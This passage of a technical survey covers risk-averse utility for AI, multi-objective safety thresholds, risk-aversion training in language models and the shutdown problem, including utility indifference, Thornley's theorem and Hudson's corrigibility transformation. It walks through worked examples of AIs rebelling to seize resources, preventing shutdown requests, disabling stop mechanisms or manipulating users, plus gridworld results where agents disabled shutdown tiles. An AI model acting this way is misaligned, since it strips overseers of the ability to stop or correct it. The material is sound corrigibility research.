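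Exponential utility is also satiable, meaning that it has a ceiling that the agent soon gets close to. With α = 0.01 per dollar, $500 provides more than 99% of the maximum utility. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, bases a safety proposal on this ceiling. Suppose an AI with bad goals thinks that it has a 50% chance of seizing unlimited resources, and that people have a 51% chance of keeping a promise to pay it if it cooperates. Failure in either case leaves it with nothing. Rebellion has an expected utility of 0.5, and a promise of x dollars has an expected utility of 0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)), which passes 0.5 at about $394. To get a risk-neutral AI to cooperate, people would have to offer it more than half the universe.

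The deal works only if the AI thinks it is more likely to be paid than to win a rebellion. An AI that is nearly certain of winning would rebel anyway, as Forethought acknowledges. Making the AI more cautious doesn't help, because an overly cautious AI may prefer a small, near-certain gain from theft to a larger but less likely payment. Suppose the AI can either steal $10 with 99% certainty or cooperate for a 51% chance of being paid $394. At a risk aversion of α = 0.01, stealing has an expected utility of 0.09 and cooperating 0.50, so the AI cooperates. At α = 0.1, stealing has an expected utility of 0.63 and cooperating 0.51, so it steals. The designer has to avoid both too little caution and too much, though the range between them is wide. At α = 0.000001, the necessary payment rises to about $3.94 million, which might still be affordable for very capable AIs.

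Exponential utility is also easier to train because the agent's choices between gambles don't depend on its wealth. A trainer can tell which gamble the agent should pick without knowing what the agent already owns or expects to receive. With square-root utility, the trainer would need to know both.

### Utility with several goals

When an agent has several goals, each episode produces a list of returns, such as G₁ for food delivered and G₂ for water. Malerba and Mannion, in *Evaluating Tunable Agents with Non-Linear Utility Functions under Expected Scalarised Returns*, a 2021 workshop paper, distinguish two ways to apply a utility function u to the list:

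- Expected scalarised returns, E[u(G₁, G₂)]: calculate the utility of each episode, then average over episodes.
- Scalarised expected returns, u(E[G₁], E[G₂]): average each goal over episodes, then calculate the utility of the averages.

If u is a weighted sum of the returns, the utility of a policy's expected returns equals its expected utility. Otherwise the two measures can rank policies in opposite ways. Suppose an agent delivers food and water, and utility is the smaller of the two amounts because people need both. Policy A tosses a coin in each episode and delivers either 10 units of food and no water or 10 units of water and no food. Policy B always delivers 3 units of each. Policy A delivers 5 units of each on average, so the utility of its expected returns is 5, against 3 for B. But each of A's deliveries has a utility of 0, so its expected utility is 0, against 3 for B.

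The right criterion depends on where the deliveries go. If each goes to a different village, half of A's villages get no food and the other half get no water, so the designer should average the utilities. If they all go to one warehouse that serves everyone, the shortages even out, so the utility of the averages is the better criterion.

The choice also affects which axioms hold. Skalse and Abate's rule of maximizing the smallest expected return averages each goal's return before taking the minimum, and it violates independence. Under this rule, A's coin toss is worth 5, although each option it mixes is worth 0. Taking the smaller delivery in each episode and then averaging satisfies all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, but requires the agent to keep a running total for each goal.

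### Strict priorities and thresholds

Some goals shouldn't be traded off against others. An agent with a *lexicographic* ordering, named after the way a dictionary sorts words, compares options on the most important goal and considers the next goal only to break ties.

Giving the top goal a very large weight, as many designers would, can fail to produce the same behaviour when the agent is uncertain what its actions will do. Suppose the first goal is to avoid breaking anything, worth 1 if the agent succeeds and 0 if it doesn't, with a weight of 1,000. The second goal is worth up to 10. If the agent knows for certain what each action will do, no gain on the second goal can make up for a loss of 1,000. But suppose a shortcut adds a probability p of breaking something and gains the full 10 points. The expected loss is 1,000p, which is less than 10 whenever p is below 0.01. The agent will therefore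 accept a 0.5% chance of damage, because the expected loss is only 5 points.

Raising the weight to a million moves the limit to 0.00001 but doesn't remove it. The larger weight also makes the second goal very hard to learn, because an error of 0.00001 in the estimated probability of damage matters as much as everything the agent could gain on the second goal.

If one goal has strict priority over another, the agent would ignore the second goal in nearly every choice, because estimates learned from experience almost never tie exactly on the first. The usual solution is to count the first goal only up to a threshold and treat all options that reach it as tied. For example, the designer might require the agent to keep the chance of damage below 1% and then collect as many points as it can. The agent then gives no priority to reducing the risk further below 1%, but the designer decides explicitly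 how much risk is acceptable.

Peter Vamplew and colleagues turned this idea into a learning algorithm, which Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2022), in *Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making*, used as their benchmark. In outline, it works as follows:

1. For each action in each state, keep two estimates: the future return on the safety goal and the future return on the main task.
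2. Cap every safety estimate at the threshold.
3. Keep only the actions with the highest capped safety estimate, and pick whichever of them has the highest task estimate. Sometimes pick another action in order to explore.
4. Observe the two rewards and the new state, and find the action that the same rule would pick there.
5. Move each estimate towards its new reward plus the discounted estimate for that next action.
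6. Repeat, exploring less and less.

Suppose three actions have safety estimates of 0, −0.2 and −3 and task estimates of 5, 20 and 40, and the threshold is −0.5. Capping the safety estimates at the threshold gives −0.5, −0.5 and −3. The agent discards the third action and picks the second. An agent that maximised the sum of the two original estimates would have picked the third.

One of the algorithm's known weaknesses is that training can stall. The agent makes random moves during training, and these can cause damage, so every way of finishing a task may look too dangerous. The agent then stops doing anything useful until it makes fewer random moves. In one of Smith and colleagues' tasks, some runs stalled around episode 2,000 and caught up only around episode 4,000.

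The threshold must also suit the scale of the safety reward. When Smith and colleagues made the safety penalties a hundred times smaller, the trained agent's score fell from 43 to 25 on one task and from 40 to −4 on another, presumably because the damage no longer crossed the threshold. Once the agent has met the threshold, it has no incentive to become even safer.

Another problem is that the estimates cover only future harm, so an agent that has already used up its allowance may act as if it had the full allowance for the rest of the episode. If the limit is one breakage and the agent has already broken something, an action that will break one more thing still passes the test. The remedy is again to add the running total of harm to the state.

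### Concave utilities against thresholds

Smith and colleagues asked whether a smooth curve could replace the threshold. Their main candidate, SFELLA, transforms each goal's value x to ln(x + 1) if x is positive and to 1 − e^(−x) if it is negative, then adds up the transformed values. A large loss on any one goal therefore lowers the total sharply, while further gains on a goal add less and less.

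The tests used four small gridworlds in which the quickest route could do harm. In Sokoban, the agent has to push a box out of its way. It can push the box into a corner, where it stays permanently, or take longer and leave it somewhere it can be moved again. In Doors, a shortcut leads through doors that the agent should close behind it. In the two bottle tasks, the agent carries bottles that it might drop, and in one of the tasks dropped bottles break. The agents received a task reward and a safety reward, but the experimenters scored them on a measure hidden from them, which subtracted points for damage left at the end. Each agent trained for 5,000 episodes and then ran 100 test episodes, and the experimenters repeated this procedure 100 times.

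| Average score after training | Plain sum | SFELLA | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakable bottles | 27.42 | 36.00 | 36.00 |
| Unbreakable bottles | 43.70 | 43.64 | 43.63 |
| Doors | 25.00 | 43.00 | 43.00 |
| Sokoban | −4.00 | 4.36 | 40.00 |

SFELLA learned faster on the first three tasks. With the breakable bottles, it averaged 6.54 during training, compared with 1.81 for the threshold agent. But it mostly failed at Sokoban. Its average of 4.36 is exactly what 19 runs scoring 40 and 81 runs scoring −4 would give, so it probably learned the safe route in about one run in five. When the experimenters multiplied the safety reward by 10, SFELLA also scored 40, so a designer using a concave curve still has to choose the right scale. By contrast, the threshold agent's final scores on Sokoban and Doors didn't change when the experimenters rescaled the task reward, because that agent never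 weighs the task against safety.

SFELLA's curve produces balance between goals, but despite the paper's title, these experiments provide little evidence about attitudes to risk. SFELLA applies the curve to the agent's estimates of expected return, which already average out the risk. Offered a sure 5 or an even chance of 0 or 12 on a single goal, the agent would compare ln 6 ≈ 1.79 with ln 7 ≈ 1.95 and take the gamble.

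A second set of experiments tested satiable utility. The agent moved between tiles that supplied food, drink and gold, while its food and drink ran down. Smith and colleagues compared SFELLA, which has no upper limit, with an earlier function called MORE, which applies an exponential utility to each goal and so has a ceiling. They raised the gold from each visit in stages from 0.1 to 1.6. By the end, the SFELLA agent was spending 258 of the last 5,000 timesteps on gold, and the MORE agent 40. The SFELLA agent gave up a little food and drink for the extra gold. The MORE agent's behaviour would be a fault in a mining robot, but it would suit an agent that is meant to stop once it has enough.

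### One agent for many utilities

An agent can also learn a whole family of utility functions and receive one of them as an instruction at the start of each episode. Malerba and Mannion trained such *tunable* agents with a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the value of each action. The agent moved around an 8 × 8 grid with three red, three green and two yellow items, while a second, pre-programmed player went after the red ones. Each agent trained on one of four families of utility:

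- linear, with a weight for each colour;
- threshold, where a colour counts only once the agent has collected enough of it;
- capped, where further items of a colour count for nothing once the agent has collected a set number;
- target, where utility rises as the agent collects the colours in set proportions.

The reward at each step was the change in the utility of the running totals. Malerba and Mannion tried four network sizes, with and without the running totals as an input, and trained six agents for each combination, 192 in all.

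In theory, the agents with non-linear utilities needed the running totals, but in practice the totals helped only some of them. They raised the average utility of the threshold agents with the smallest networks from 4.9 to 9.0, but slightly lowered that of the threshold agents with the largest networks, from 12.9 to 11.6. Malerba and Mannion suggest that larger networks could work out their totals from the items missing from the grid, since every episode starts with the same number of each colour. The result therefore doesn't show that agents can do without the totals when the grid gives no such clues.

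The harder utilities were also harder to learn. Without the totals, the average for linear agents rose from 12.8 with the smallest network to 24.3 with the largest, while for target agents it fell from 16.9 to 0.5, because the larger networks got stuck in poor policies. (Scores from different families aren't comparable, but the trends are.)

On one fixed board, Malerba and Mannion counted how often agents reached an outcome that no other agent had improved on for every goal at once. Medium-sized capped agents with running totals did so in 31.6% of episodes, compared with 18.0% for the largest linear agents without running totals. When they did, the outcome was the right one for the utility they had been given only 35.4% of the time for the capped agents, against 64.2% for the linear agents. Multiplying these figures gives roughly 11% and 12%, so neither group followed its instructions reliably.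 Most of these agents revealed preferences other than the ones specified, even though the reward was correct throughout.

### Risk aversion in language models

Language models have attitudes to risk even without training meant to instill them. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) measured how much expected value models give up for certainty. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash gave up about 5% at the lowest stakes and about 15% at $10 million, while Qwen3 8B stayed close to risk-neutral at all stakes. Some of this caution may be a by-product of ordinary training. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025) studied 50 models and found that training them to be harmless, helpful and honest made them more risk-averse, even in economic forecasts, where caution can be costly.

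Developers can deliberately train caution by optimizing Conditional Value-at-Risk (CVaR), the average over a chosen share of the worst outcomes. In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning from human feedback to train a single model that lets users set this share when they run it. They report that the model adapts to different settings, much as Malerba and Mannion's agents were meant to adapt to different utilities. CVaR suits the aim of preventing rare but severe outputs, but it isn't an expected utility. If the share is the worst half of outcomes, a sure 1 point scores 1 and an even chance of 0 or 12 points scores 0, so the agent prefers the sure point. But if a coin toss first decides whether the agent gets its choice or nothing, both options score 0 and the preference disappears, which violates independence.

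Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, trained for expected utility instead, using an exponential utility function with α = 0.01. They tested whether caution learned on small gambles would carry over to gambles up to 98 orders of magnitude larger, since nobody can safely train an AI on real chances to seize power. Before training, Qwen3-8B chose the safe option in 2% of the largest gambles. Training it to imitate worked answers raised this rate to about 70%, training it on pairs of better and worse answers raised it to 52%, and directly adjusting its internal activations raised it to 39%.

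None of these methods is strictly reinforcement learning, but Zhang and colleagues also trained a reward model that could be used for it. The reward model scored suitably cautious reasoning above reckless or timid reasoning in 99.6% of pairs. That is encouraging, although recognizing good reasoning is easier than producing it. A model that still gambles in three cases out of ten is far from a dependable safeguard, as Zhang and colleagues conclude.

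Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, came closer to reinforcement learning. They wrote the preference down as a "constitution", a list of first-person statements such as "I am risk-averse, not timid", along with the exponential formula. Training then repeated three steps:

1. The model answers an open-ended question, such as whether to leave a secure job for a better-paid one. It doesn't see the constitution.
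2. A frozen copy of the original model, with the constitution in its prompt, calculates how likely it would have been to write each word (strictly, each token) of that answer.
3. Each word gets a reward equal to the logarithm of the copy's probability minus the logarithm of the model's own. A policy-gradient update, the same kind of update that REINFORCE makes, then raises the probability of words with high rewards.

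The reward therefore measures how closely the model's responses match those of a copy that is given the constitution, so the model can learn the copy's mistakes too. It never scores a choice between gambles. Dhoot and colleagues tried twelve versions of the constitution and tested the resulting models on medium, high and astronomical stakes. The table gives the share of correct choices for the best version on each model.

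| Model | Before training | After training | Copy with the constitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.443 | 0.537 | 0.846 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.187 | 0.393 | 0.858 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.097 | 0.856 | 0.873 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.138 | 0.905 | 0.878 |

These figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers picked the best version by its score on the same test. The gains on the Gemma models are too large for this selection to explain, but those on the Qwen models are modest. The content of the constitution affected the results. Qwen3.5-9B averaged 0.445 after training on an unrelated constitution about the keeper of a mineral museum, almost the same as before training, and 0.287 after training on a risk-seeking one.

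The Qwen models did much better when questions took other forms, such as describing the odds in words or asking the model to act through a software tool. The best-trained versions averaged 0.90 and 0.95 on these questions, while models trained on worked gambles with Zhang and colleagues' methods averaged between 0.46 and 0.57. Without a menu of options, the models trained on worked gambles often used the format of their training answers and staked the whole budget. On Gemma, though, models trained on worked gambles did as well as the constitution-trained models or better.

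Too much caution is harder to measure than too little. One test question offers a choice between an 82% chance of $749 and an option with an 80% chance of about $2,000, a 6% chance of $10.50 and a 14% chance of nothing. With α = 0.01, $749 is almost as good as $2,000 and $10.50 is worth little, so the agent should choose the option with the lower chance of leaving it with next to nothing. That is the first option, at 18% compared with 20% for the second. At α = 0.1, $10.50 is worth enough that an overcautious agent takes the second option. A risk-neutral agent also takes the second option, because it averages $1,670 and the first averages $614. A wrong answer could therefore come from an agent that is too cautious or from one that is risk-neutral.

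On questions of this kind, Gemma-4-31B scored lower after training with every version of the constitution. Another test suggests that excessive caution was at least part of the reason. When Dhoot and colleagues offered gambles only slightly better than the safe option, the trained model answered without doing the calculation and was too cautious every time, so it had not learned how much risk to avoid.

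Under the constitution, this caution applies only to the model's own resources, and the model should follow users' wishes with their money. This sensibly addresses the worry about costly caution in Ouyang and colleagues' study, and it may partly explain why the trained models were less consistently cautious with a user's money than with their own. Training also unintentionally made all four models more inclined to prefer immediate rewards, although the constitution doesn't mention timing.

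## Training preferences that depend on a condition

A designer may want a preference to hold only under a certain condition. For example, they may want the agent to cooperate with a partner who has cooperated, or to keep working unless someone has asked it to stop. A Markov reward can express such a preference if the agent can observe the condition. Training gets harder when the agent can also influence the condition. An agent can't undo what its partner did in the last round of a game, but it may be able to keep someone from pressing a stop button, and it has a reason to do so if it expects more reward when the button isn't pressed.

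### Cooperating with a partner who has just cooperated

In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained a language model on a conditional norm: don't defect against someone who has just cooperated. The model played the iterated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players repeatedly choose, at the same time, whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get 3 points each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0.

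The model was Gemma2-2b-it, chosen because it is small enough to run on individual devices. In each round it received the payoff table and both players' previous moves, and had to answer "action1" or "action2". The prompt never mentioned the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation or defection, so that the model wouldn't just repeat what it had learned about the game in earlier training. PPO, a policy-gradient algorithm that limits the size of each update, adjusted the model after each batch of rounds. The model's opponent was either tit-for-tat (a fixed strategy that copies the other player's last move) or a second language model learning at the same time.

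Tennant and colleagues compared four rewards. The *game* reward is the model's own points. The *deontological* reward, named after the ethics of duty, is −ξ if the model defects after its partner cooperated in the previous round, and 0 otherwise. The *utilitarian* reward is the sum of both players' points. The fourth reward is the game reward plus the deontological reward.

Whatever the partner does, the model earns one point more in the current round by defecting than by cooperating, and the partner earns three points fewer. The table shows how much reward the model gains in that round by cooperating instead of defecting, based on these differences.

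| Partner's last move | Game | Deontological | Utilitarian | Game plus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | −1 | ξ | 2 | ξ − 1 |
| Defected | −1 | 0 | 2 | −1 |

If the penalty is more than one point, the combined reward favours cooperating with cooperators and defecting against defectors. The utilitarian reward favours cooperating with everyone. The deontological reward doesn't affect what the model does after its opponent defects, so that behaviour depends on the model's earlier training and on chance.

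Tennant and colleagues report that the models learned strategies in line with their moral rewards. When they trained a model on its own points for half of the episodes and then switched to a moral reward, the model unlearned its selfish strategy. Some of the moral strategies carried over to several other games with payoff tables. The moral rewards taught the models to act on something other than their own score, even though the training prompt asked which action would achieve the highest possible score in points.

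Cooperation with a tit-for-tat partner is weak evidence that the model has learned the norm, because a selfish but patient player would cooperate too. Cooperating earns 3 points a round, while always defecting earns 4 points once and then 1 point a round. A partner that always cooperates is a better test, because a selfish player would defect against it. Tennant and colleagues also ran their core experiments against partners that always cooperated, always defected or chose at random. To check for a bias towards one action label, they repeated the baseline training with the two labels swapped, and the overall course of learning stayed the same.

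*MoralReason* (2025) provides some support from written dilemmas. It describes training models towards a chosen moral framework with 150 steps of reinforcement learning. Models trained towards utilitarianism or deontology moved towards that framework on dilemmas unlike those in training, but training towards virtue ethics remained difficult.

The norm covers how to treat a partner who has cooperated, but doesn't require the model to bring about cooperation. In slides on their paper, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi note that learning agents in such dilemmas are most likely to end up defecting against each other. Two agents that do so would never incur the deontological penalty, because neither one's partner has cooperated. An agent can therefore satisfy a conditional preference by keeping the condition from arising. In this game, that leaves both players with a poor score, but with a stop button,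 the main danger is that the agent will prevent the button from being pressed.

### A utility function that switches

The simplest way to make an agent stop on request is to give it two utility functions and a button that determines which one applies. The agent gets utility from stopping if someone presses the button, and from running otherwise.

Say that running is worth 10 when nobody has pressed the button. After a press, stopping is worth 2 and continuing to run is worth nothing, so the agent stops willingly. There is a 0.5 chance that someone will press the button, and the agent can prevent this at a cost of 1. Its options are worth:

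- Leave the button alone: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6
- Prevent the press: 10 − 1 = 9

The agent prevents the press because doing so gives it a higher expected score, even though it would have obeyed if someone had pressed the button. More generally, prevention raises the expected score whenever the probability of a press times the 8 points at stake is more than 1, which means whenever that probability is above one in eight.

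Making stopping more attractive can cause the opposite problem. If stopping were worth 14, leaving the button alone would be worth 12. An agent that could press the button itself, losing 1 by doing so, would get 13, so it would shut itself down when nobody wanted it to.

### Utility indifference

*Utility indifference*, which Stuart Armstrong proposed in 2010, makes up the difference exactly. After a press, the agent receives the utility of stopping plus a correction:

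correction = expected utility of running if nobody presses − expected utility of stopping if someone presses

Here the correction is 10 − 2 = 8. Leaving the button alone is now worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (2 + 8) = 10. Preventing a press is still worth 9, and the agent would also get 9 if it pressed the button itself, so it leaves the button alone.

The correction has to be fairly accurate. In this example, if the designer sets it more than 2 points too low, the agent goes back to preventing the press, and if the designer sets it more than 2 points too high, the agent presses the button itself. These margins are proportional to the reward the agent loses by interfering. If it loses only 0.1, an error of more than 0.2 brings the problem back.

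The larger difficulty is that the correction cancels every loss from stopping, including losses the designer wants the agent to avoid. For example, a robot might have a brake that it needs only for stopping. If it dismantles the brake and uses the parts elsewhere, the value of running rises from 10 to 10.5, but the value of stopping falls from 2 to 0. The correction rises to 10.5 to compensate, so the robot gets 10.5 whether or not anyone presses the button. It would get only 10 if it kept the brake, so it dismantles it. For the same reason, it won't give up even 0.1 in value to repair a broken stop mechanism.

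Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, trace these faults to a result that Nate Soares and colleagues proved in 2015. Before the button's state is settled, a utility-indifferent agent acts exactly as if it were certain that nobody would press it. So it has no incentive to maintain machinery that matters only during a shutdown, to make sure people have the information they need to decide whether to shut the agent down, or to avoid building helper agents that won't stop when asked.

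Jessica Taylor's *causal indifference* (2016) fixes some of these problems. The agent plans for a world in which someone presses the button and a world in which nobody does, and gives each world a weight that its actions can't change. With equal weights, leaving the button and the brake alone is worth 6. Trying to prevent a press loses 1 in both worlds and gains nothing, so it is worth 5. Dismantling the brake is worth 0.5 × 10.5 + 0.5 × 0 = 5.25. The agent therefore keeps the brake and leaves the button alone, without any correction. It also avoids building helpers that won't stop, but it still has no incentive to keep people properly informed.

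### Conditions for human control

Carey and Everitt use a two-stage model to work out when these methods succeed. The agent makes a first decision, which may influence whether a person asks it to shut down, and then decides whether to comply. They call an agent *shutdown instructable* if it meets three conditions:

- Obedience: if the person asks for shutdown, the agent and any helpers it has created shut down with probability 1.
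- Vigilance: the agent makes sure that the person asks for shutdown whenever, on the information they have, continuing would be worse than stopping.
- Caution: shutting the agent down does no harm on average. This keeps the agent from making itself indispensable, for example by taking over something that would collapse without it.

Together, these conditions guarantee that the person's expected utility is at least zero, a neutral level. If continuing is worse than stopping, the person asks for shutdown and gets it. Otherwise, continuing is at least as good as a harmless stop.

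An agent can shut down at the right times and still leave people without control. Carey and Everitt give the example of a chatbot whose user may or may not value the conversation. The chatbot could manipulate the user into giving the wrong instruction and then do the opposite, so that it stops exactly when stopping is better for the user. But if the user came to value being obeyed for its own sake, this chatbot would score −1, while shutting down would score 0. Carey and Everitt prove that obedience by the agent and vigilance by people are necessary and sufficient for the agent to remain no worse than shutdown when people's values change, provided the change doesn't make people less vigilant.

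Utility indifference produces a weaker version of shutdown instructability, in which the agent obeys only the requests that its own policy allows to arise. Even this requires four assumptions:

1. If the agent makes whatever first decision is best on the assumption that nobody asks for shutdown, the person remains vigilant.
2. After that decision, the agent is still able to obey.
3. Whatever the agent does, there is some chance of a request and some chance of no request. The correction compares averages over these two cases, so neither can be empty.
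4. Shutting down never does harm on average, whatever the agent has done.

The designer must also set a large enough penalty for ignoring a request. The first two assumptions concern the failures the designer is worried about, since an agent that dismantles its brake may no longer be able to obey. Causal indifference requires only that some obedient policy exists, but it also assumes that the person stays vigilant when the agent is indifferent.

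Carey and Everitt propose maximizing the reward with obedience, vigilance and caution as explicit constraints. This is sound by construction, but checking vigilance and caution requires the person's true utility function. As they acknowledge, a designer who had that function could train the agent to maximize it directly. Their conditions are more useful for judging other training methods than for training agents.

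### Thornley's theorem

Switching utility functions is only one design, and a different design might avoid the problem. In a 2024 paper, *The Shutdown Problem*, Elliott Thornley set out to show how general the difficulty is. Thorstad restates the result. An agent can leave the button alone, act to make a press less likely, or act to make one more likely. The theorem assumes that:

- the agent's ranking of two options doesn't depend on which other options are available;
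- its preferences are transitive;
- it prefers a higher chance of the better lottery;
- it doesn't care if probability moves between two lotteries that it rates as equal;
- it predicts what it will choose later and takes this into account now;
- it doesn't care whether it has tried to manipulate the button, only about what happens as a result.

An agent that meets these conditions will reliably prevent a press if it prefers what it expects to happen without one, and will reliably cause a press if it prefers what it expects to happen after one.

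In the proof, each action amounts to a gamble between the same two futures, one with a press and one without. The last assumption rules out any preference between the actions themselves, so the agent picks the action that makes the better future most likely. The theorem covers manipulation that requires no sacrifice from the agent, so it has no threshold like the one-in-eight threshold in the example above.

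An agent can meet all six conditions and still leave the button alone if it prefers neither future. Utility indifference makes the two futures exactly equal in utility, and POST leaves them unranked. An agent that does prefer one future will leave the button alone only if it fails one of the conditions. Thornley's critics focus on the last condition, because a designer could try to train an agent to dislike manipulating its button. Thornley argues that this aversion would be difficult to train by hand.

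### Whether it matters that someone asked

Thorstad argues that the theorem concerns unconditional preferences, while safety depends on what the agent prefers once someone has asked it to shut down. He extends Thornley's model so that a person may make this request before the agent decides what to do about the button. The request can affect the agent in two ways.

A shutdown request can change what the agent believes. A person who urgently asks for a shutdown may know of a danger that the agent has missed. In the example, running is worth 10 and stopping is worth 2. If a disaster would be worth −100 and the agent thinks its probability is q, the expected value of running is 10 − 110q. This falls below 2 when q is above about 7%, so a request that raises q that far makes the agent prefer to stop. This is consistent with all six of Thornley's conditions, because the agent now prefers the future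 in which the button is pressed.

A request to stop can also change what the agent values about its own conduct. An agent that cares about respecting people's wishes may be indifferent to manipulating the button when nobody has asked it to stop, but averse to manipulating it once someone has. Such an agent violates Thornley's last condition, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

Thornley's theorem therefore doesn't show on its own that advanced agents will resist requests to shut down. Thorstad accepts that agents may not always do what people want, but compares this to his dog, which sometimes disobeys him but won't eat him. He thinks an agent that causes a catastrophe after emphatic warnings would have to be far less concerned with human preferences than one that sometimes disobeys.

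However, an agent that obeys requests may still try to prevent them. Suppose the agent will always stop if asked, there is a 0.5 chance of a request, and the agent can switch off its microphone beforehand, which lowers its payoff by 1. Its expected payoff is 6 if it leaves the microphone on and 9 if it switches it off. These are the same numbers as in the button example, but the agent makes this choice one step earlier. Thorstad's own definition of the problem requires that agents not prevent requests in situations where continuing would lead to catastrophe, but an aversion that applies only after a request gives the agent no reason to leave the microphone on.

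Thorstad's argument about beliefs is stronger. If people ask for shutdown exactly when continuing would lead to the disaster, leaving the microphone on is still worth 6, while switching it off is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−100) − 1 = −46. The agent prefers to leave the microphone on because a request would indicate that continuing leads to the disaster. But this works only if the agent counts the disaster as bad and expects the person to recognize it. Thorstad draws on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries to serve a person's preferences while learning what they are. Carey and Everitt point out that such an agent may ignore instructions if it starts with mistaken beliefs about those preferences, or if the person isn't fully rational.

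The disagreement is therefore about how much an agent will care about people before anyone trains it to respect the button, which Thornley's theorem doesn't settle. Thorstad's suggestion is still useful to a designer, who can penalize the agent for ignoring requests once it can observe them, much as Tennant and colleagues penalized the betrayal of a cooperator. The designer would also have to penalize actions that prevent requests from being made or heard.

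### Rewarding the agent as if it had refused

Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, doubts that designers can penalize such actions one by one. There may be too many ways to block a request, and the agent may notice some that people have missed. A goal is *corrigible*, in Hudson's sense, if it gives the agent no incentive to avoid changes that people make through an approved channel. Shutdown counts as one such change. The method turns an ordinary goal into a corrigible one in three steps:

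1. Let the agent refuse any request at no cost. It then has no reason to pay for a way of preventing requests.
2. For each action, predict the total return that the agent would get under its original goal if it took that action and refused all requests. Pay this prediction as the reward, whether or not the agent actually refuses.
3. Add a small bonus δ if the agent chooses to accept requests.

In Hudson's notation, the new reward for an action a is

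R_C(s, a) = Q(s, a with refusal) + δ if the agent accepts

where Q is the predicted return. The agent receives this reward as soon as it has chosen an action, before carrying it out, and the new discount factor is 0. The agent therefore cares only about the reward for its current choice. It can still act with the future in mind, because the prediction includes the future.

The next table applies this to an agent whose original goal assigns a value of 10 to running and 2 to being shut down. As before, the chance of a request is 0.5, preventing it subtracts 1 from the value, and δ = 1.

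| Choice | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone, refuse requests | 10 | 10 |
| Leave the button alone, accept requests | 6 | 11 |
| Prevent the request, refuse requests | 9 | 9 |
| Prevent the request, accept requests | 9 | 10 |

Under the original goal, the agent does best by refusing requests and worst by accepting them, but under the transformed goal it does best by leaving the button alone and accepting any request that arrives. A larger bonus wouldn't give the agent a reason to cause requests, because it gets the bonus for being willing to accept them, whether or not one arrives.

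Hudson proves that the transformation makes a goal corrigible if the original goal doesn't include its own survival as an end in itself. Until the first request arrives, the agent also performs as well as it would have under the original goal, provided that the rest of the world reacts to it the same way under both goals. The transformed goal gives the agent no incentive to resist an interruption partway through an action or to tamper with its reward, because the agent has already received the reward for that action.

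The method still has weaknesses. If preventing a request doesn't reduce the agent's reward, the agent is indifferent between preventing it and leaving the button alone, so Hudson advises designers to make interference reduce the reward at least slightly. Even then, the transformed reward for leaving the button alone is higher only by the amount that prevention loses, which is 1 in the table. If the predictions overrate prevention by more than this, the agent will prevent the request, however large the bonus is.

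The robot with the brake would also still dismantle it, because a robot that refuses all requests gets 10.5 without the brake and 10 with it, and the transformation adds the same bonus to both. Hudson acknowledges that an agent may prevent its own shutdown as a side effect and suggests combining the method with incentives for conservative behaviour. An extension discourages agents from creating other agents that resist changes, but it assumes that the designer can identify every action that would create such an agent.

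### Training with the transformed reward

In most environments, the predicted returns can't be calculated exactly, so Hudson estimates them with an *actor-critic* method. One part of a neural network, the actor, chooses actions, and another part, the critic, predicts the return. The critic can learn the return from refusing only if training includes some refusals. One way to ensure this is to let the "accept" choice take effect only some of the time during training.

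Hudson tested the method in two gridworlds. In one, the agent had to cross two tiles to reach a goal worth 32 points. Each tile had a 90% chance of shutting the agent down and a button that disabled the tile. One tile stood for the approved channel, whose requests the agent could refuse, and the other for an unapproved channel. The agent was meant to disable only the unapproved tile and accept a shutdown from the other.

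In the other gridworld, the agent got 1 point for each piece of fruit, ripe or unripe. Picking a supervised piece of unripe fruit had a 90% chance of triggering a request to replace the agent's policy with one that picked only ripe fruit. The agent was supposed to pick fruit as if nobody were watching and accept any such request.

The table compares the transformed reward with four alternatives. The percentages for the first gridworld come from 64 training runs with both tiles active at the start, and those for the second from 32 training runs, each tested on 1,024 boards.

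| Training scheme | Accepted shutdown | Accepted new policy, fruit on 60% of tiles | Accepted new policy, fruit on 20% of tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 6.3% | 5.1% | 5.1% |
| Small bonus for each accepted request | 6.3% | 5.1% | 5.1% |
| Large bonus for each accepted request | 9.4% | 96.4% | 74.4% |
| Agent unable to refuse | 0.0% | 30.0% | 64.5% |
| Transformed reward | 89.1% | 97.7% | 95.0% |

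Since the approved tile requested a shutdown only 90% of the time, 89.1% is about as high as the rate could be. Two of the 64 agents trained on the transformed reward still disabled the approved tile. When neither tile was active, all 64 reached the goal, so the training didn't make them worse at the task.

The agents that couldn't refuse requests learned to avoid being asked, much as Thornley's theorem predicts. In the first gridworld, 62.5% of them disabled the approved tile, and none accepted a shutdown. In the second, when fruit was plentiful, they picked an average of 0.33 pieces of supervised fruit per board, compared with 7.82 for agents trained on the ordinary reward.

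The results for the large bonus are harder to interpret. In the first gridworld it was 128 points, four times the reward for reaching the goal, so an agent that had learned to maximize its reward would have accepted shutdown, but hardly any did. All the agents had begun by practising routes on which they refused requests, and the bonus came only when a shutdown happened. The transformed reward added 8 points each time the agent chose to accept, even if no request followed. Some of its advantage may therefore come from being easier to learn, and the experiment doesn't separate this from the effect of its incentives. The second gridworld provides clearer evidence that the incentives differ, because agents trained with the large bonus often passed up ripe fruit next to them to look for supervised fruit and get the bonus.

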